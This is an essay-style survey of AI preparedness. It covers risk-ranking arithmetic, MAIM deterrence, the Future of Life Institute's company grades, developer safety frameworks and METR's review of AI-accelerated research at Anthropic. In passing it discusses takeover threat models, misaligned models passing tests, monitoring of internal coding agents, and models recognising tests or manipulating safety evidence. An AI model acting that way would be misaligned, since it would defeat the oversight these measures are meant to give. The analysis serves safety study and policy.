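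These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the two outcomes are equally bad and that both risks are equally hard to halve. They show that the dispute is largely about probabilities. Someone who thinks building superintelligence will probably lead to takeover is right to put alignment far ahead of everything else, but someone who thinks takeover is fairly unlikely has good reason to work on the other problems too, especially those that few people are studying. MacAskill and Moorhouse say alignment still gets much less attention than it should, and they don't use this argument as a reason to do less about it.

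### Whether a list can show readiness

A different objection applies to every list here, even one with only alignment on it. Most of these lists name a problem without specifying what would count as solving it, so a government could work on every item for years and still not know whether it was ready. Engineers can establish that a technology is ready because they have agreed on the evidence, the threshold and who judges it. But no one can say when society has become resilient enough or competitive pressure low enough, and no one can ever cross off unknown unknowns. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold for severe harm open because they think society should set it, not Google DeepMind.

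One reply is that the lists have a more modest purpose. Mitre offered the five problems as a way to check whether a defence strategy had overlooked something, and Shah and colleagues call their paper a research agenda with many problems still open. This reply is fair, but anyone who makes it accepts the objection, because a list that only sets priorities can expose gaps in a plan but can't show that the plan is sufficient.

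A more ambitious reply is to write criteria for the items that allow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine learning researchers. Another item that can be checked is whether there is a treaty requiring broad international consent before anyone sends missions beyond the Solar System. The Anthropic checklist proposes a demanding test for a company's safety rules: they should still work if a rival adopted them and had them applied by someone who thought the danger was nonsense, so they can't rely on that person's good judgement. The checklist also calls for trusted outside organisations to judge the evidence, which would make the assessment independent, as it is in engineering.

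Criteria can also be set too early. Amodei says that Anthropic repeatedly drew lines in its safety policy that seemed important in advance and turned out to be silly. This is a good reason to revise criteria openly as people learn more, but developers still need criteria, because without them nobody can tell whether a developer has met its goal or quietly lowered it.

Alignment is the hardest item to write a criterion for, because a misaligned model might behave well in every test. Alignment researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that they would probably not understand the problem well enough in time, and were even less likely to know that they understood it. Shah and colleagues propose that developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe. In the four kinds they describe, a developer argues that a model is too weak to cause severe harm,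 that monitoring would catch it in time, that its training gave it the right goals, or that researchers understand its inner workings well enough to rule out harm. In 2025 they thought that the argument from weakness might soon stop working and that the argument from understanding was still far off. A developer with a stronger model would therefore have to rely on the arguments from monitoring or training.

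## Pillars of preparedness and how to grade them

Some frameworks reduce preparedness to a few pillars, rather than a long list like the grand challenges, and treat a serious failure in any pillar as dangerous. Because there are so few pillars, people can work out how the chances of success combine and try to grade each pillar separately.

### Alignment, deployment decisions and coordination

One simple model of AI risk assumes that if anyone deploys an unaligned AGI, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Avoiding this depends on three pillars. The first is technical alignment, which means learning how to build a safe AGI and how to recognise one. The second is whether the organisations able to deploy AGI understand the danger and hold back unsafe systems. The third is coordination between those organisations, which determines how much pressure each is under to deploy first. Each pillar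 has three grades.

| Pillar | Strong success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Someone finds a solution that everyone can use before anyone can deploy AGI | Researchers find a solution months or years after AGI becomes possible, and can tell that it works | The solution comes decades too late, or nobody works on the right problem |
| Deployment decisions | Leaders can always tell true solutions from false ones, and hold back when they should | Leaders are fairly good at this and listen to their technical staff | At least one organisation would deploy an unsafe system |
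| Coordination | Nearly all countries agree on the danger and control access to computing power | Developers cooperate, or one has a strong lead, so nobody feels undue pressure to deploy | Developers are under strong pressure to deploy unsafe systems |

Strong success on one pillar can largely make up for weakness on the others. In the model's example, scores of 33, 33 and 34 or of 90, 5 and 5 would both reach the target of 100 points. But each pillar needs at least a little success, because even an easy alignment method that takes few resources achieves nothing if the leading developers don't adopt it.

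Partial success can also fall short. In one imagined scenario, Google DeepMind has a huge alignment team and is almost ready to deploy an aligned AGI when it receives false intelligence that Microsoft is about to deploy its own AGI. DeepMind's chief executive thinks his company's system is more likely to be safe, so he deploys it without being quite sure that it is ready. It turns out to be unaligned and kills everyone. The technical work was good, and the decision was defensible given what he believed, but neither company could reliably check the other's progress.

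### How the chances combine

Suppose that all three pillars must succeed, that each has an 80% chance, and that success on one doesn't affect the others. The overall chance is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Three pillars that each look fairly safe give only about a 51% chance of avoiding disaster. For an overall chance of 80%, each pillar would need a chance of about 93%. These figures change a lot if the pillars depend on one another, or if strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

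| Assumption, with each pillar at 80% | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| All three must succeed, and they are independent | 51% |
| All three must succeed, and they always succeed or fail together | 80% |
| All three must succeed, and no two ever fail together | 40% |
| Any two are enough, and they are independent | 90% |

Some dependence between the pillars is likely to help. A competent world that understood the risk would do better on all three, and a tool that revealed an AI's real intentions would make deployment decisions much easier. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with a 95% chance of success on each pillar, or less competent, with a 65% chance. Each pillar still averages 80%, but the chance of succeeding on all three is 57%, up from 51% if the pillars were independent. Other links lower the chance of success. For example, more developers might solve the technical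 problem sooner but would find it harder to coordinate.

The difference between 51% and 90% depends entirely on whether one pillar can substitute for another, much as GPT-5's distance from AGI depended on how researchers combined its ability scores. Nobody has the data to determine which rule is right for preparedness, but the arithmetic shows that three reassuring grades do not guarantee a reassuring total.

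Readers of the model objected to its starting assumption, arguing that people may be able to control the first generation or two of AGI by restricting its uses or detecting its deceptions. On a view that one commenter attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the disaster comes only with the first unaligned AGI capable of taking over, so the state of the pillars matters by that deadline. Before then, weaker systems may help with alignment research, give people a convincing warning, or do damage that makes a good response harder. They may also move the deadline, for instance by making a takeover more difficult.

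The objection improves the model by adding Brundage's question of whether preparations are on track to finish in time. It also shows that a partial success, such as an alignment solution that arrives some years after AGI becomes possible, requires every developer to wait for it. If the chance that they all wait is 90% in each year, the chance that they hold out is 81% for two years, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

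### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Governments can try to stop a rival that won't coordinate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a three-part framework for national security. They doubt that voluntary industry pauses can stop the race between states, so they look to the history of nuclear weapons for alternatives.

| Part | Threat or aim | What it requires |
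|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Rival states that try to dominate through AI | Intelligence on rival projects, the ability to sabotage them, and clearly communicated steps of escalation |
| Nonproliferation | Terrorists and other rogue actors | Knowing where advanced AI chips are, protecting model weights from theft, and technical safeguards against malicious use |
| Competitiveness | The state's own military and economic strength | Military adoption of AI, domestic chip factories, laws for AI agents, and measures against the disruption that automation causes |

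Hendrycks and colleagues call their theory of deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that races towards superintelligence may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or it may keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Either outcome threatens the other states, so they have a reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly degrading a training run and in the extreme case by attacking the datacentre. Because each state knows this, none dares to race ahead. They think that sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers already deter one another in this way.

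The main criticism is that deterrence may stop working as AI projects become better protected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that deterrence requires states to have red lines that they can monitor and have clearly communicated, and rivals must believe that those states are able and willing to act. A method of sabotage may also work only once, because the victim will fix the weakness it exploited.

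Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are not advocating attacks. They present MAIM as a description of how states will behave anyway, and strikes on datacentres as a last resort. They also propose ways to make it more stable, such as building datacentres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside. Their reply answers the charge of recklessness better than the charge of instability. A training run aimed at dominance is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch because it may look just like a commercial run, so a state could attack by mistake or wait too long.

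The first two parts can also conflict. Nonproliferation requires security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, while deterrence works only if rival states can still breach that security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security would have to fall between these two levels. A government that protected its AI projects very well could therefore weaken the deterrence meant to restrain it.

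*Superintelligence Strategy* also makes a case for tracking a few dangerous capabilities instead of AGI. The dangers it describes come from AI that can attack critical infrastructure, help make biological weapons or speed up AI research, and none of these requires a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks. A model could be an expert in virology and still fail to follow a film. Each capability suggests its own response. If models become good at virology, for instance, companies that synthesise DNA need to screen their orders. Tracking these capabilities is more useful to a government than debating whether AGI has arrived, provided the government keeps looking for dangers that aren't on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some future weapons that nobody can foresee today.

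They distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and change as people try to solve them. Making AI chips report their location is a tame problem, while enforcing export controls is a wicked one. Tame problems are much easier to grade, so a government could get good marks for its chips even if smuggling continued as before.

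### What experts agreed on in 2023

Grading preparedness requires knowing what good practice is. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety and governance practices that labs might adopt. It invited 92 people, and 51 answered. On average, 85.2% of them agreed with each practice. Some practices had nearly unanimous support, including external model audits, which 98% favoured.

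This shows that many demands on AI companies were already mainstream among specialists, some of whom worked at the labs, but not that the practices work or that all 50 together would be enough. People can easily agree that a lab *should* do something when the question leaves out the expense and what the lab would have to give up. The 41 people who didn't answer may also have been less enthusiastic. If all of them had disagreed with everything, average support would have been 47%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on who took part.

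The survey also didn't measure what labs were doing. Despite the near-unanimous support for outside audits, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found three years later that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

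- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous abilities
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, privacy and military use
- safety frameworks, the companies' published rules for managing severe risks
- existential safety, or preparation for AI that matches or exceeds people
- governance and accountability, such as legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing, which also covers lobbying on AI laws

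The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. Each domain has a written scale from A to F, but the reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth zero.

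| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
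| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Of the eight companies also in the December 2025 edition, only Meta improved its overall grade, from D to D+. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same.

Small differences between letter grades mean little, because the institute rounds scores down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. OpenAI could have received a C+ if one of the seven reviewers had graded it a full letter higher in a single domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much too large to come from rounding.

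Averaging the domain grades also lets a company make up for a poor plan for controlling advanced AI by publishing more information. If existential safety is an essential pillar, the lowest grade is a better guide than the average. By that rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and six companies would fail instead of three.

### Grades for existential safety

Existential safety was the industry's weakest domain. Reviewers looked at each company's strategy for AGI, how it monitors the models its own staff use, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. A grade of C requires a basic strategy. A B requires clear alignment objectives and technical methods that are likely to prevent a catastrophe, and an A also requires quantitative safeguards. The institute found no company with a public, quantitative plan that put a limit on the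 risk of losing control, so none met the standard for an A.

The leading companies scored above the others mostly because of their research. The institute counted 46 relevant publications by Anthropic since 2023, 40 by Google DeepMind and 28 by OpenAI, compared with nine by Meta, four by Alibaba Cloud and none by the other four companies. The reviewers still found that the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

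That verdict applied to Google DeepMind even though its researchers had published a detailed agenda for preventing severe harm from AGI. The agenda left many problems open, and the reviewers were grading whether a company had a credible plan to control AGI, which takes more than good questions and a large research programme.

Even the better measures are incomplete. At OpenAI, an AI system reads the full record of what the company's internal coding agents do, including their reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. This is a real safeguard against a misaligned model. But OpenAI also told the institute that staff had used a model widely before external testers finished checking it.

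One reviewer also criticised the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". The criticism is fair if interpretability is a company's whole plan. But detecting a dangerous goal does help to prevent harm when somebody has the authority to act on it, for example by refusing to deploy the model. The institute couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

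### How the companies responded

Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company said its customers could add the safety controls they needed, and that it was risky to let a few companies decide in private what was safe. Mistral has a point about one indicator, which credits companies for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards, because this is very hard to do once the weights are public. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and Mistral had published neither.

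Companies had responded to the December 2025 edition in more general terms. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that it would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities" (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it invested heavily in safety research and tested its models rigorously, internally and with independent experts. OpenAI's 2026 grade for risk assessment tied for the highest, which gives some support to its claim about testing, but the grade was only a C+.

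The same Euronews report says reviewers had faulted Anthropic for ending its human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. By the 2026 edition, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. These trials are among the most direct ways to test whether a model makes a weapon easier to build, so their absence is a clearer sign of decline than a small change in an average score.

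Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This probably affects some of the grades. One indicator records whether a company supports a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. A careful company could disagree with the call and decline the survey. But neither indicator belongs to the existential safety domain, where anyone can easily check that the plans are missing.

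A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes largely from what companies choose to publish. The institute says it can't always tell a bad practice from a secret one, and it has to assume that official reports are true. For example, it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, although theft could make every other safeguard useless. A low grade therefore means a company hasn't shown that it is prepared, and a high grade would depend partly on trusting what the company says.

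Grading companies one at a time is also a poor way to assess coordination between them. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the institute found that in every case this support was conditional on several companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms they could all verify. None of the companies promised to go first, and none specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

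## Safeguards required at each capability threshold

The leading AI companies haven't agreed on what would make them pause together, but each has published a policy on when to strengthen its own safeguards. This policy, called a *safety framework*, states which safeguards are required when a model reaches a given level of ability. It connects capability readiness to preparedness because the developer has to show that it can handle the danger once a model can do something dangerous.

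The procedure is much the same at every company. The company tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold it set in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must put a safeguard in place. Someone then decides whether the safeguard is good enough for the company to proceed, and the company publishes an account of the decision.

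### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an archive of AI policies, summarises the October 2024 version. Models of that time needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need ASL-3. The October version also replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold, so an unclear result would count against the model.

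Claude Opus 4 produced such a result in spring 2025. According to the model's system card, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, participants in one trial drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so Opus 4 may have helped only slightly or a great deal.

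Anthropic concluded that it could not tell whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, the day it released Opus 4. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day under ASL-2, because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

To stop users from getting dangerous help from the model, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of content about weapons. To make the model harder to steal, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because a model's weights are a very large file, copying them out slowly would give staff time to notice a theft.

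The decision is probably the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. Anthropic accepted the expense, and that some questions would be wrongly blocked, without proof that the safeguards were necessary. It has kept them since, and in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

But Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, it revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the weights. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a *jailbreak*, a prompt that defeats the safeguards,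 than from a theft. The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would be more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, before it had to meet the standard.

### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's current thresholds come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company still described that framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the table takes them from the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

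| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; at a higher threshold, replaces one of the few specialists who could design new ones | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without people | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
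| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, probably because of automation | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: for several months, progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress accelerates substantially over historical rates; at a higher threshold, AI replaces any Google team that works on improving AI |

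The biological thresholds are fairly similar, but the AI research thresholds differ widely. A company progressing twice as fast as in 2024 would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower one, but would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. It is therefore hard to interpret a statement that a lab has crossed its threshold without knowing which lab it is.

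At OpenAI, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. This difference became important on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it released a month later as GPT-6 Astra. As with ASL-3, this uncertainty was enough to trigger action.

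For automated AI research, Google DeepMind recommends protecting model weights at up to level 4 of RAND's five security levels, which should stop most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic recommends roughly the same level for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to reach it. It plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development, and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems.

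At all three companies, the people who decide work for the company or sit on its board. At Anthropic, they are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy. After approving a risk report, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind assigns decisions to internal councils.

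### What has changed since the first frameworks

The first frameworks contained firmer promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) said it would not release a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, or keep developing one if the risk was critical. Google DeepMind's first version, in May 2024, was more of a research plan.

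Since then, all three have made some of their commitments depend on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

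Anthropic went furthest in its February 2026 rewrite. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations by itself. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

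That argument is sound as far as it goes, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. Its remaining commitments depend on its competitors. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that meets its AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will also delay development until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

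Neither condition seems to hold in late 2026. OpenAI's best model roughly ties Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Anthropic has no clear lead, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no company with a credible plan for controlling advanced AI. The policy therefore does not currently require Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this does not commit it to a pause. If every developer waits for proof that the others are careful, none has to act first, which is one reason some labs have begun to discuss shared limits.

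Companies have also changed which dangers they track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that it no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found unconvincing. OpenAI's original Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should still watch for such a model even though the problem needs a response from society. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

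Some changes strengthened the policies. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praised that version for covering the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while only OpenAI's staff are using it. The first version had barely mentioned this risk. The critique still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

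The frameworks have also gained some legal force. GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Covered companies can still rewrite their frameworks, but they must now have one.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The threshold for AI research affects the others most, because faster research could bring a model to all of them before the safeguards are ready. It is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

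If computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3³, they must improve as much in one year as they normally would in three. Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. She puts the speed-up in algorithms at two to three times. She then assumes that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that with the same computing power, doubling the output takes four times the labour. The speed-up would therefore take four to nine times the labour. Because easy discoveries also run out sooner, she settles on about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

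The staff figure is weak evidence, since METR has found that people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. But Cotra's general point holds even if the numbers are very different. By the time overall progress has doubled, AI has already much more than doubled researchers' output, so a threshold based on overall progress gives a late warning.

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, taking an unusually close look at whether Anthropic had reached this point. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's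 internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's internal benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

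METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's policy requires the pace of progress to be double both the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much and the rate it would expect today without AI. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic has just passed the first test, provided METR's baseline is the right one. It falls short on the second, because progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, which makes the ratio 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, read the same report and thought Anthropic had already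 crossed the threshold, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question.

Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best material. METR could share its main conclusions and say where it relied on redacted evidence, but it could not publish its reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, or Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing the methods might speed up the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. However, the redactions mean that readers must take the most important part of the finding on trust.

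### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic changed its account twice within about two weeks, in filings for its planned stock market listing. On 26 October 2026 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) compares the three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and finds no separate announcement of the decision.

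A day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall pace. Some readers may also discount such a filing. *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest from Ghosts in the Machine, repeats a warning from TechCrunch that such a document is both disclosure and marketing.

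Allowing a company to act on expectations is sensible when measurements lag behind research, because the work behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it. But nobody outside the company can check its expectations. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

It is also unclear what the decision requires. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. Read literally, that requirement doesn't yet apply if Anthropic as a whole has crossed the threshold but no single model has. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

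### Developers as their own judges

METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why outside review matters. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had come out since, including its own tests. It thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

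The next report, in August, shows how a true statement can leave the wrong impression. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two, but wrote in the private version that it "seems plausible" that the speedup exceeded that factor (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Readers of the public report could not have known it was so close.

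AI will make self-assessment harder still. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI does much of the research behind a safety case, developers consider whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence.

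Anthropic largely accepts the objection to self-assessment. Its policy states that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best judges of safety arguments. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must not get all their income from companies like it. They receive a nearly unredacted report and can publish criticism, though not confidential details. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with employee-like access. He says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

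These measures are much better than self-assessment alone, and METR's reviews show that an invited evaluator can disagree in public. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can proceed even after a critical review. An engineering programme that followed GAO's guide would have an independent team determine the rating. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most public information about AI and its risks still comes from the companies.

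### Revising a threshold as it comes near

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed it. The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. It would not count as met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the point at which AI starts to improve itself faster and faster, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

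The timing looks bad, but there is reason to doubt that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold. It published each change with an explanation and a marked-up comparison, and just four months later it declared that the revised threshold had been met. If it had wanted to avoid the consequences, it could have written a narrower definition or waited for clearer data.

Anthropic has changed the required safeguards more than it has changed the threshold. It used to list specific controls for each future level, but it found the lists too rigid and now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that they have contained the risk. Lists do go out of date, and nobody knows exactly which controls an AI that automates research will need. But the change gave Anthropic more discretion over the systems it understands least, because outsiders can check whether a company has installed a particular control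 more easily than they can agree on whether an argument is strong.

Anthropic has said it may rewrite the policy again. On 2 December 2026, three weeks after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic still listed the July version as current.

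## Proposals of 2026 to pace development by a shared measure

Safety frameworks let each company set and revise its own thresholds. In autumn 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI began to argue for limits shared by all the leading labs, and OpenAI suggested placing those limits on a trend line. A lab whose models reached a certain point on the line would have to stop there until it showed that it could still understand and monitor them.

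### The warnings of September 2026

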